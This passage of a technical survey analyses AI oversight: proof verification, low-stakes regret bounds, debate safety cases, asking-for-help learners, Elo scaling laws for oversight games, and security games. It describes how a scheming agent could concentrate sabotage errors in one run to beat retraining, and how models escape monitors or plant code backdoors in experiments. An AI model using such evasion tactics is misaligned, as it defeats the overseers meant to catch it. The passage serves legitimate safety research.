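- *A* is a concave function of the model's parameters, so that its graph never curves upwards;
- for some parameters of size less than *B*, *A* is at least 1 − ε/2;
- the logarithms of the model's word probabilities change at a rate of at most *K* as the parameters change;
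- the exchange contains at most *C* tokens, which are words or parts of words.

After at least 4*C*²*B*²*K*²/ε² examples, the verifier accepts the model's answers with an expected probability of at least 1 − ε. A proof system with messages half as long needs a quarter as many examples.

Amit and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't satisfy the concavity assumption. Read literally, the assumption is even stricter, because a concave function of unbounded parameters must eventually fall below zero unless it is constant, and a probability can't be negative. Limiting the parameters to a bounded region would fix this, but the theorem still wouldn't cover ordinary networks. Amit and colleagues have no convergence proof for reinforcement learning, the method closer to how companies now train language models on problems with checkable answers.

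Their experiments used a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The model proves its answer by giving a pair of whole numbers. For 212 and 159, it answers 53 and gives the pair 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both numbers, which together guarantee that the answer is right. The table shows the results on pairs of numbers the model had not seen in training.

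| Training | Right answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None given |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, the model gave the right answer to almost every question but could prove only about three in five. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap but took more than a month on one graphics processor. Showing the model some of the steps by which Euclid's algorithm finds the proof worked much better, and each of those runs took about 75 minutes. The model also proved answers that needed more steps than its training examples showed, so it had learned more than how to carry out those steps.

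A user of the best model can rely completely on the 96% of answers that pass the check. Most of the others are right too, but the user can't tell which. This requires a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer, and each new task needs its own verifier and, with current methods, its own trained model. Such verifiers exist for arithmetic, but nobody knows how to write one that checks whether a contract is fair.

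## Bounding total harm when each mistake is small

If no program can check every answer, some wrong ones will get through. An overseer can still limit the damage when each wrong answer does little harm and training soon corrects the system that gave it. In *Low-Stakes Alignment*, Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This definition excludes situations where a system could quickly seize control or corrupt its own training.

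Christiano imagines a low-stakes world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. Such a world can still be dangerous, because if people can't tell which steps are harmful, the harm can build up a little at a time.

### From regret to harm

Suppose an AI system makes *T* decisions. Let *h* be the most harm one decision can do, counting all its later consequences, and let *k* be the delay, in decisions, before training takes a decision into account. (Christiano writes ρ for *h*.) His goal is for the system to do at most O(*hk*√*T*) worse than an aligned one, meaning one that does what its developers intend. The argument has five steps:

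1. The system keeps training on the decisions that come up in use, so nobody has to predict the difficult ones.
2. The reward accurately measures how good each decision was.
3. The system is able to learn a strategy that behaves well.
4. The training method has low regret compared with that strategy, growing only as √*T*.
5. The total harm equals this regret, so it also grows only as √*T*.

The last step needs a proof, because early decisions affect later ones. Suppose an aligned system takes over after the first *t* decisions, and let *V*(*t*) be the value of everything that results. Then *V*(0) is the value with an aligned system throughout, and *V*(*T*) is the value of what really happens. Going from *V*(0) to *V*(*T*) takes *T* changes, each replacing one aligned decision with the real one. Each change lowers the value by at most *h*, and these losses add up to the regret that training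 keeps low.

Suppose a coding assistant makes a million changes to a program. A bad change costs at most $10 before someone reverses it, and training lags 100 changes behind. Ignoring constants, the bound is $10 × 100 × 1,000 (the square root of a million), or $1 million, compared with $10 million if every change were bad. After 100 million changes, the bound is $10 million, or 10 cents per change.

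The company could get a tighter bound by running 100 copies of the assistant and giving each one every hundredth change, so that each copy learns from one change before making its next. Each copy would then have a regret of about $1,000, for a total of about $100,000.

The simplest version of the bound multiplies the maximum number of mistakes by the maximum harm from each. If the assistant makes at most 50 bad changes and each costs at most $10, the total harm is at most $500, whichever changes they are.

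Now suppose that one of the million changes could destroy the only copy of the company's customer records, worth $50 million. The largest harm *h* is now $50 million, so the bound is $2.5 billion. This bound is true but useless, since the company couldn't lose much more than $60 million even if every change were bad. If the 50 mistakes were spread at random, the chance of losing the records would be only 1 in 20,000. But a limit on the number of mistakes doesn't determine which changes are mistakes, and retraining the assistant afterwards wouldn't restore the records.

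### Testing the premises on bounded players

A limited network may be unable to learn a good strategy. If the best strategy it can learn is wrong in a fraction ε′ of cases, the harm can include a further *h*ε′*T*, which grows in proportion to *T*. At a 1% error rate, this extra harm is $100,000 over a million changes and $10 million over 100 million changes.

The proof that training has low regret also requires a convex loss, which has no poor local minima where training can get stuck. Neural networks' losses aren't convex. Christiano replies that poor training holds back aligned and misaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best strategy that training can find. He adds that any satisfactory approach must explain why an aligned system isn't much harder to find than a misaligned one. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't reduce the harm. If neither debater can find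 the flaws in obfuscated arguments, the system may keep making the same mistakes.

Accurate rewards are expensive because they take the judge's time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) works out how much more harm a learner can do when it gets fewer of them. Suppose a learner makes at most 10 mistakes when the judge labels all of a million decisions. If the judge labels a random 1% instead, the learner notices only about one mistake in 100, so its expected number of mistakes can rise to 1,000. If each label costs $1 and each mistake costs $10, labelling every decision costs up to $1,000,100, including the mistakes. Labelling 1% costs $10,000 and allows up to $10,000 of expected harm, and this $20,000 total is the lowest the bound gives for any labelling rate.

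The labels must also be right, since a judge with a consistent blind spot can mislead the learner indefinitely.

The questions may also change over time. Christiano accepts that a system may do badly for a while after a change, but expects retraining to fix this with little harm. A standard regret bound compares the learner with one fixed strategy. If the best strategy changes 99 times, at regular intervals, and the learner starts again each time, its regret is about 10 times what it would be if the best strategy never changed. If the questions change faster than training can respond, the learner never catches up. Christiano thinks similar bounds should hold against a moving target, but he gives informal arguments for this, not a proof.

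A player may make mistakes only when they would do the most harm. The bound still holds in this case, because it is calculated as if every mistake did the largest possible harm. But someone has to establish how large that harm could be, including any harm that several mistakes could do together.

### Carrying an error rate into deployment

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to an AI agent that does research for an AI company in an isolated datacentre. The agent works on a question for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, then the company resets the datacentre.

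Suppose that debate training has reduced the agent's error rate to ε′. Unfamiliar questions could raise it again, and an agent that only pretended to be honest during training could change its behaviour afterwards. The company therefore continues to hold a debate about every action and retrains the agent every *k* steps with the same rewards. Buhl and colleagues argue that this keeps the error rate below a somewhat higher limit, ε. They suggest a bound on lost value of

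O(*hk*√*T* + *h*ε′*T*).

The first term covers the time it takes to adapt, and the second covers the errors that remained after training.

Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible. They then argue that sabotaging the research would take some number *Z* of bad actions, and that an agent with a low error rate can't take that many in one run. They call the second claim straightforward to support, but a low average error rate is not enough to support it. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and sabotage takes 10 bad actions. If errors were independent, roughly one run in ten million would contain enough of them. But an agent that makes 10 errors in one run out of ten, and none in the others, has the same error rate. It could do this without contact between runs by deciding at random in each run whether to make the errors. If all 10 bad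 actions fit between two rounds of retraining, the retraining comes too late to prevent the sabotage.

A further safeguard might still catch the sabotage. The company trains a separate checker, holds several debates about the finished paper, and uses the paper only if it passes every debate. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques and that it fails when a few errors can do great harm. One of their ideas for such cases is to apply the training to candidate actions before the agent carries them out.

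### Asking before an irreversible decision

Trial and error can't work if the first mistake is irreversible. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of a learner with two possible actions. One gives a reward of 1 in every round, and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. If the learner doesn't know which is which, no method can guarantee that it chooses correctly the first time. Kosoy calls such a state a trap, and notes that methods that keep exploring at random eventually fall into every trap they encounter.

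Her solution lets the learner hand a decision to an advisor and watch what it does. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every situation it must have some minimum chance of choosing a best action. Where every action is safe, an advisor that acts at random is good enough.

The learner starts with a list of *N* hypotheses, each of which describes the environment and the advisor's behaviour in it.

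1. The learner draws a hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and adopts the best strategy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the learner delegates the decision.
3. It updates its beliefs and drops any hypothesis that has become very unlikely.
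4. After a fixed number of rounds, it draws a new hypothesis.

If the learner plans about *m* rounds ahead, its total regret grows as *m*^(3/4) and the number of decisions it delegates grows as *m*^(1/4). For a million rounds, this suggests a regret of about 32,000 out of a possible million, and about 32 delegated decisions. But these figures leave out several factors, including *N*^(3/2) in the regret. With *N* = 100 hypotheses, that factor is 1,000, and the regret bound exceeds the total reward available unless *m* is more than a trillion.

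*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use the list of environments and allows infinitely many situations. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, so the product of all the payoffs is the probability of never having one. The learner never sees these probabilities, and its only feedback comes from asking a mentor what to do. As the number of decisions grows, the total risk it adds relative to the mentor and the share of decisions on which it asks must both approach zero.

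They assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If two situations are a distance *r* apart, taking the mentor's action for one situation in the other adds a risk of at most *L* × *r*, where *L* is a constant. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections, and which of two actions is right varies unpredictably from section to section. The learner makes a million decisions and asks for help 1,000 times, so it must guess in at least 9,000 sections. About half of its guesses are wrong. If *L* is 1, a wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, but the learner takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would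 certainly have avoided one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, any learner that asks about a shrinking share of its decisions becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The proof relies on mentors whose behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with a finite Littlestone dimension *d*, the learner can succeed by combining two methods. It asks for help at random times and uses multiplicative weights to learn from the answers, which limits the number of mistakes. Before taking an action, it also asks for help if its situation is too far from every recorded one in which the mentor chose that action, which limits the harm of each mistake.

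Total harm is again at most the number of mistakes times the largest harm from one mistake. Here the learner keeps that harm small by asking, whereas in Christiano's setting the environment has to keep it small. Suppose that one number describes each situation and *L* is 1. Over a million decisions, the learner in the 2025 version of the algorithm asks about 32,000 times and makes about 32 mistakes, each adding at most 0.1% risk. The total added risk is about 3%, leaving out *d*, logarithms and constants. The table shows the results when each situation takes *n* numbers to describe, with the same factors left out.

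| Quantity | How it grows | *n* = 1 | *n* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, 2024 algorithm | *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)) | 100,000 | 720,000 |
| Added risk, 2024 algorithm | *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) | 1% | 52% |
| Requests, 2025 algorithm | *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) | 32,000 | 530,000 |
| Added risk, 2025 algorithm | *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)) | 3% | 53% |

With ten numbers, the learner asks about more than half of its decisions and still has no useful guarantee. Including the missing logarithm, which is about 14, would raise both risk bounds above 100%. Even without it, the 2024 bound falls to 1% only after 10^42 decisions. Computation is also an obstacle, because the 2024 algorithm keeps a weight for every policy on a list that can have about 10^54 entries for *d* = 10 and a million decisions.

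The 2025 paper also extends the guarantee from safety to reward, in environments that have traps and never reset. Its proof counts it as a catastrophe when the learner is led somewhere the mentor would not have gone. If the total added chance of this is at most 3%, the learner loses at most about 3% of the available reward. This learner approaches its mentor's performance, while Kosoy's can do better than a mediocre advisor.

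Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It has to measure the similarity of situations perfectly, and recognising unfamiliar situations reliably is still an open problem. The guarantee also depends on a fixed rule for when to ask. A trained network that decides for itself when to ask could fail to do so for the one decision that matters.

The assumption that the mentor is almost always safe raises a further difficulty. In an oversight game, the mentor would probably need the help of a debate to make the hardest decisions, so the assumption would have to hold for decisions that rely on the debate.

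Some later work does not use a mentor. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), the learner may abstain from acting, and it learns only where it can guarantee that an error would not be catastrophic. Its regret bound also worsens exponentially with the number of values needed to describe a situation. The method requires abstaining to be safe, which is true for a trading program but may not be for a robot in the middle of an operation.

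Caution also reduces reward. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) measures this loss for a controller that must be safe in either of two possible environments. The controller can't commit to a strategy that suits only one environment until it has enough information to tell them apart. Suppose committing would earn a reward of at most 100 and holding back at most 60. If the evidence is so weak that the controller must hold back at least half the time, its average reward will be at least 20 below the maximum of 100, however well it is designed.

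## Oversight success as a function of the capability gap

Most theorems about oversight describe a player's limits in detail, for example by its circuit size, its memory or the sub-claims it can answer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) instead use a single number, a rating like a chess player's. They have language models of different strengths play against each other, record who wins, and extrapolate to larger differences in strength. They don't assume that any player uses an equilibrium strategy, or even a good one.

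### Elo ratings

Elo ratings predict the result of a game from the difference between two players' ratings. If the overseer's rating is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the exponent is 1 and the overseer has 1 chance in 11. Another 400 points reduce this to 1 in 101. The numbers 10 and 400 are conventions from chess, and adding the same amount to every rating changes nothing. (The curve is logistic, like the one in a common model of people who choose imperfectly between options.)

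### From general ability to skill at a game

Engels and colleagues call the overseer the Guard and its opponent Houdini. They tested 14 language models and gave each model separate ratings for the two roles in each game. They chose the ratings for which the formula best matched the observed win rates.

They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The models' ratings ranged from 1103, for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, to 1377, for a version of GPT-4o. The measure is imperfect, since voters may reward a pleasant style as well as ability.

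The central assumption is that skill at a game depends on general ability *g* in a simple way. Below some level *g*₁, a model can't play the game at all, and its game rating stays at a low plateau *E*₁. Above a higher level *g*₂, it already plays as well as possible, and its rating stays at a high plateau *E*₂. In between, the rating is

*E*₁ + *m*(*g* − *g*₁),

where *m* is the slope.

At a slope of 1, each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. If one of two evenly matched players gains 100 points of general ability, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 57% with a slope of 0.5, and to 76% with a slope of 2. If both players improve, the difference between their slopes matters. For example, if the Guard's slope is 1 and Houdini's is 2, and both gain 200 points after starting evenly matched, the Guard's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%.

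Engels and colleagues tested the assumption with a counting game. Two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. The language models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings showed both plateaus with a rise between them, though the weaker models fitted the pattern less well.

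The oversight games didn't always show every part of the curve, so for each game the researchers compared a straight line with versions that had a lower plateau, an upper plateau or both. They used the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, so a plateau was added only if it improved the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

### The four games

The games differ in what the Guard has to do:

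- In Debate, two models argue for different answers to a question, and the Guard picks one.
- In Mafia, five Guards try to identify and vote out the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Backdoor Code, Houdini alters a program so that it still passes its tests but fails on one input that Houdini chooses. The Guard inspects the program for a backdoor.
- In Wargames, Houdini plays an AI system trying to escape from a company, and the Guard plays its monitor. Each submits five actions for each of five simulated months, and a third model decides what happens.

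Engels and colleagues plot the fitted slopes instead of listing their values, so the table gives only their direction.

| Game | Guard's rating as general ability rises | Houdini's rating as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Stays flat |
| Mafia | Rises faster than Houdini's | Rises |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | Rises | Stays mostly flat |

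The flat line for debaters is encouraging because it suggests that a judge can remain effective against very persuasive models. One would also expect it when two debaters argue against each other, since a stronger opponent can expose a stronger liar. The pattern held on three question sets, but on a fourth, BoolQ, neither the judges nor the debaters improved much. Each set had only 20 questions, so the results may depend heavily on the choice of questions.

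Backdoor Code is the most worrying case, but its slope is steep only because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection when a stronger model wrote them. Stronger models' advantage should level off once nearly every attempt produces a working backdoor. The game also scores the Guard only on altered programs, so a Guard that flagged everything would always win, whereas a real reviewer has to let good code through.

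### A ladder of overseers

If a Guard is too weak to oversee a much stronger system, it could oversee a system slightly stronger than itself, which would then oversee the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Using more, smaller steps makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed, so each added step is another chance to fail.

The trade-off is simplest when both slopes are 1:

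1. Let Δ be the difference in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini. Divide it into *n* equal steps, so that each Houdini is Δ/*n* points more capable than its Guard.
2. Let *a* be the Guard's head start, the number of points by which its game rating exceeds that of an equally capable Houdini. Houdini's lead in each game is then Δ/*n* − *a*.
3. By the Elo formula, the Guard wins each game with probability 1/(1 + 10^((Δ/*n* − *a*)/400)).
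4. All *n* Guards must win, so the chance of success is this probability raised to the power *n*.

The table shows the result for a gap of 800 points.

| Steps | Each step, head start of 400 | Whole ladder, head start of 400 | Whole ladder, no head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 86% | 23% | Below 0.01% |
| 20 | 89% | 9% | Below 0.01% |

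With a head start of 400, four steps are best. Smaller steps can't raise the chance of success at each step above 91%, the Guard's chance of beating an equal opponent, so beyond some point they only add more chances to fail. Without a head start, even the smallest step has at most a 50% chance of success, and a single large step is always best.

When the Guard has a very large head start, the best number of steps follows a simple rule. The chance of failure at each step is then close to 10^((Δ/*n* − *a*)/400), and the total chance of failure is about *n* times that. Setting the derivative with respect to *n* to zero gives

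*n* = Δ ln 10 / 400,

or one step for about every 174 points. For a gap of 1,500 points the rule gives 8.6, and the researchers' numerical search found that nine steps were best.

If the slopes differ, the Guard's advantage over an equally capable Houdini changes as capability rises. In the numerical results, several steps work better than one only if the Guard would have this advantage at the midpoint of the capability gap. If Houdini's curve is flat, extra steps don't help, because the first Guard faces a Houdini of the same skill at every capability level. These calculations all assume steps of equal size, and unequal steps might work better.

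Engels and colleagues applied the theory to their four games. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance of successful oversight is 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. These chances fall further as the system to be overseen gets stronger. Debate's figure is by far the highest, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. Wargames has the lowest figure, although its slopes are as favourable as Debate's. Houdini often escaped in these games, and a flat curve helps little if the escape rate is high throughout.

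These numbers are far from any ordinary safety standard. With slopes of 1 and a gap of 400 points, a 99% chance of success would require a head start of about 1,120 points, which means the Guard would have to beat an equally capable Houdini in about 99.8% of games.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

The tested models differ by at most 274 points. A Houdini 400 points above even the weakest Guard would have a general rating of 1503, 126 points above the strongest model tested. All four success rates therefore depend on the fitted lines continuing beyond the data. This matters a lot for Backdoor Code, because even the strongest Houdinis barely won half their games against the weakest Guards. The experiments date from early 2025, and today's strongest models are well outside the range of the fits.

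A single rating also assumes that skill is transitive, so that a better Guard is better against every Houdini. Suppose one Guard catches 90% of logic errors and 10% of arithmetic errors, while another does the reverse, and one Houdini plants only logic errors and the other only arithmetic errors. All four models would get equal ratings, and the formula would predict a 50% chance of catching the error in every game, when the true chance is always 90% or 10%. Either side could benefit from knowing about these differences, the overseer by choosing which Guard to use and the attacker by choosing which kind of error to plant.

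Multiplying the steps' chances of success assumes that the steps are independent. If the same blind spot decided all four steps in the example with a head start of 400, the ladder would succeed 76% of the time instead of 33%. Correlation can raise a ladder's chance of success, but it also limits how much repeated checks and majority votes can improve each step, just as shared blind spots did in prover-estimator debate.

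A more basic problem is that the theory assumes the stronger model can be trusted to oversee the next model once a Guard wins a game. A judge who picks the right answer in a debate learns something about that question, but not whether the debater would be a reliable judge. A deployed system would also get more than one attempt. If a Guard has a 99% chance of catching each backdoor, independently of the others, it has only a 37% chance of catching 100 in a row.

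The models also played from fixed prompts, without training for their roles, and later work suggests that this can matter. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, debated before weaker judges on coding, puzzle and formal mathematics tasks. Best-of-*n* selection, which generates several candidate arguments and keeps the one that does best, improved accuracy. Selecting arguments for a particular judge sometimes led to overfitting, though longer debates reduced this. Optimising both sides worked no better, within the margin of error, than optimising the proposer against an unchanging critic. Optimising debaters against the judge could therefore change the flat line reported for them.

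*When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends checking that the critic recognises correct answers better than the judge does before using debate on a new kind of task. Elasky and colleagues had identified this condition. The check is more useful than comparing general ability because two models with the same overall rating can differ greatly on a particular task. The post also reports that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message and that removing the later rebuttals made almost no difference to the judge's verdicts.

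A reader commenting on *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that the post's main measure, an F1 score that combines missed answers and false alarms, could make random guessing look like a gain from debate. If half the answers are correct, a judge who accepts half of them at random has an F1 score of 0.50, averaged over correct and incorrect answers. A judge who accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40, although both are right half the time. Results reported as F1 scores should also include accuracy.

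On the curves fitted in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the judge's resistance to deception limits debate, since only the judge's ability affects the result.

### Why a weaker player can still have a guarantee

Under an Elo curve, the overseer's chance of winning approaches zero as the gap in game ratings grows. But in doubly-efficient debate, an honest player with limited computation can beat an opponent with unlimited computation. The counting game shows how both can be true. A model's chance of winning depends on its opponent's skill until it learns to say 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. After that, no opponent can beat it if it moves first.

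In terms of the fitted curves, a theorem of this kind means that Houdini's rating has an upper plateau, and that the Guard's plateau is higher than Houdini can reach. (The Elo formula can only approximate a certain win, which would require an infinite lead.) A line fitted to models that haven't found the winning strategy doesn't show such a plateau. Mafia and Wargames may not have one, because nobody designed their rules to make an honest strategy win.

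The theorems also give the judge more help. In Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames, the Guards have no strong ally against a stronger opponent. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest debater that can run the whole procedure helps the judge. Engels and colleagues' version of Debate includes a second strong debater, but its simple format doesn't require either side to write out an argument that the judge can check step by step.

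A guarantee for the honest strategy doesn't ensure that a particular model can carry it out. In cross-examination, for example, a critic that misses one faulty gate in ten will lose a tenth of its debates against an author who makes one error per debate, and only testing that critic would reveal its miss rate.

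## Security games against imperfectly rational attackers

Elo ratings estimate how often an attacker wins, but an overseer with limited time must also decide what to check, which depends on where an attack is likely. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in physical security, where a few guards protect many targets from attackers who don't always pick the best target.

In a Stackelberg security game, a defender commits to a random plan for covering a set of targets with a limited number of guards. The attacker watches long enough to learn how likely each target is to be guarded, but not where the guards will be on a given day, and then attacks one target. The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether it is guarded. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) surveys the uses of this model. Los Angeles airport began using it in 2007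 to randomise checkpoints on its approach roads, and the US air marshals have used it for scheduling since 2009.

### One guard and two targets

Suppose a shop has one guard, a vault and a till. A thief gains 4 from the vault or 1 from the till if the target is unguarded, and nothing otherwise. The shop loses whatever the thief gains. If the guard covers the vault with probability *c* and the till the rest of the time, the thief expects 4(1 − *c*) from the vault and *c* from the till. Both equal 0.8 when *c* is 0.8. With any other coverage, one target would be worth more than 0.8. In equilibrium, the guard therefore covers the vault 80% of the time and the till 20%, and the shop's expected loss is 0.8 whichever target the thief chooses.

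The shop can do better against a less careful thief. If he picks a target at random, the shop can keep its guard at the vault and lose only 0.5 on average. But a perfectly rational thief would always rob the till if the guard stayed at the vault, and the shop would lose 1.

Quantal response describes attackers between these extremes. If *U*ᵢ is the attacker's expected payoff from target *i*, he attacks it with probability

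e^(λ*U*ᵢ) / (the sum of e^(λ*U*ⱼ) over all targets *j*).

The parameter λ measures how closely the attacker follows the payoffs. He chooses at random if λ is zero and almost always chooses the best target if λ is very large. With two targets, his choice probabilities follow the same logistic curve as in Elo ratings. In 1995, McKelvey and Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibria, in which every player makes such errors. Security researchers usually assume that only the attacker makes them, because the defender can work out her plan on a computer.

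If the guard never leaves the vault, the thief robs the till with probability e^λ/(1 + e^λ), which is also the shop's average loss. The loss is less than 0.8 only if e^λ is less than 4, so λ must be below ln 4, or about 1.39.

A less extreme plan works against a wider range of thieves. At the equilibrium, both targets are equally attractive, so a quantal-response thief chooses each half the time. Moving one percentage point of coverage to the vault lowers the expected loss there by 0.04 and raises it at the till by only 0.01. So unless the thief is perfectly rational, the shop gains by covering the vault slightly more than at the equilibrium. If λ is 1, the best coverage of the vault is about 93%. The table shows the shop's average loss.

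| Coverage of the vault | Random thief | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 | Perfect thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (equilibrium) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 93% (best for λ = 1) | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

λ can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the payoffs. If every payoff were ten times as large and the thief's behavior stayed the same, λ would be a tenth as large.

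### Ties that only a perfect attacker breaks

When a game is not zero-sum, planning for a perfectly rational attacker can be riskier than planning for an imperfectly rational one. Sinha and colleagues give an example with two guards and four targets. The losses in the last column follow from the payoffs in that example.

| Target | Coverage in equilibrium | Attacker's average payoff | Defender's average loss |
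|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 0 | 4.67 |

The attacker is indifferent between the four targets, and the usual definition of equilibrium assumes that he then picks the one that is best for the defender. Under that assumption, she loses 0.5. The standard justification is that she could make target 1 slightly more attractive than the others by moving a tiny amount of coverage away from it. A perfectly rational attacker would notice the difference, but a person probably wouldn't. Under quantal response, he picks each target a quarter of the time, whatever λ is, and her average loss is about 2.1. She could limit her expected loss to 2 against any attacker by always guarding target 4 and covering target 3 at least a third of the time.

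### Experiments with human attackers

Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California tested such defences on people recruited online. In its game, three guards protect eight gates, modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Players see the reward and penalty for each gate and the probability that a guard is behind it. In one round, attacking a particular gate gained 8 points if it was unguarded and lost 3 if it was guarded. The chance of a guard was 59%, so the attack was worth about 1.5 points on average.

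In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (2013), Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues extended experiments they first published in 2011. They estimated λ from earlier players' choices, computed the best coverage against an attacker with that λ, and compared it with other defences in seven sets of payoffs. At least 80 people played each game. The quantal-response defender did significantly better than one that assumed a perfectly rational attacker in six of the seven sets. It also beat a maximin defender, which minimises the worst expected loss, in all seven.

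Players chose a gate other than the one with the highest expected payoff about two thirds of the time. Quantal response also predicts that the gate with the highest expected payoff is the most likely choice, so it predicted individual choices no better than a model in which players always maximize expected payoff. It did better at predicting how choices would spread over the other gates. In one game, about 10% of players chose a gate with a reward of 1 point and a penalty of 10. Defences that ignored all choices below some cut-off had left this gate almost unguarded, and the defender lost 6 points for each successful attack there.

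*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) soon superseded this result with a defence called MATCH, which uses no model of human choice and instead limits how much an attacker's mistake can hurt the defender. If the attacker loses one point by making a mistake, the defender may lose at most one point more than she would under his best attack. The equilibrium in the four-target example breaks this rule, because the attacker loses nothing by choosing target 4 but the defender loses about four extra points. In a zero-sum game, an attacker's mistake can only help the defender, so MATCH gives the ordinary equilibrium.

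Pita and colleagues collected data from 8,823 games played by 363 people. Across 100 new sets of payoffs, MATCH did significantly better than the quantal-response defender in 42 and significantly worse in six. The players' choices didn't fit quantal response in 83 of the 100. When the researchers estimated λ separately for 15 of the payoff sets, the values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, and MATCH was still significantly better in eight and never significantly worse. But they chose all 15 from the sets where MATCH had already done better, so this second test favoured MATCH. The wide range of λ is a bigger problem for quantal response, because it suggests that λ depends on the game as well as the person.

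Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the formula for quantal response but changed what goes into it. In their model, called SUQR, people don't calculate expected payoffs. They weigh up the target's coverage, reward and penalty separately and add the results:

−9.85 × coverage + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty.

The penalty is a negative number, so a penalty further below zero makes a target less attractive. Raising a target's coverage by ten percentage points reduces the odds that someone attacks it rather than another target by about 63%, and raising its reward by one point increases those odds by about 45%. This model fitted the choices in 51% of the 100 earlier games, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

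Nguyen and colleagues then tested a defender based on SUQR in 22 sets of payoffs, with 547 people playing 11,102 games in total. The table shows the number of sets in which each defence was significantly better. The first row gives the 2012 comparison.

| Attackers and game | Model-based defence better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response, online players, 8 targets | 6 | 52 | 42 |
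| SUQR, online players, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| SUQR, intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| SUQR, online players, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| SUQR, online players, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts were 27 current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. Their λ under ordinary quantal response was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the online players, so they chose somewhat better but far from perfectly. SUQR's advantage over MATCH shrank both against the experts and in the larger game. Estimating new weights restored most of the advantage in the larger game, but Nguyen and colleagues had too few experts to estimate new weights for them.

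Much of the SUQR defender's advantage over MATCH came from a better description of what players want. When Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the same description and tuned its limit on losses, the SUQR defender won only five sets and lost three. A good defence against people seems to need some knowledge of their preferences, but not necessarily a prediction of their choices.

### Attackers who learn from experience

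All these players faced each plan once. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues asked people to play poachers in five rounds spread over several weeks. The map had 25 cells and nine rangers. Everyone faced the maximin defence in the first round, and after each round the researchers re-estimated their models and changed the patrols. About 38 people completed all five rounds in each version.

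The first estimates of SUQR wrongly gave coverage a positive weight, as if poachers were attracted to rangers. Kar and colleagues proved that the best defence against such an attacker involves no randomness, so some cells never get a ranger. They traced the positive weight to how people judge probabilities. Players treated low and medium coverage as lower than it was and high coverage as higher, and a model that allowed for this gave coverage a negative weight.

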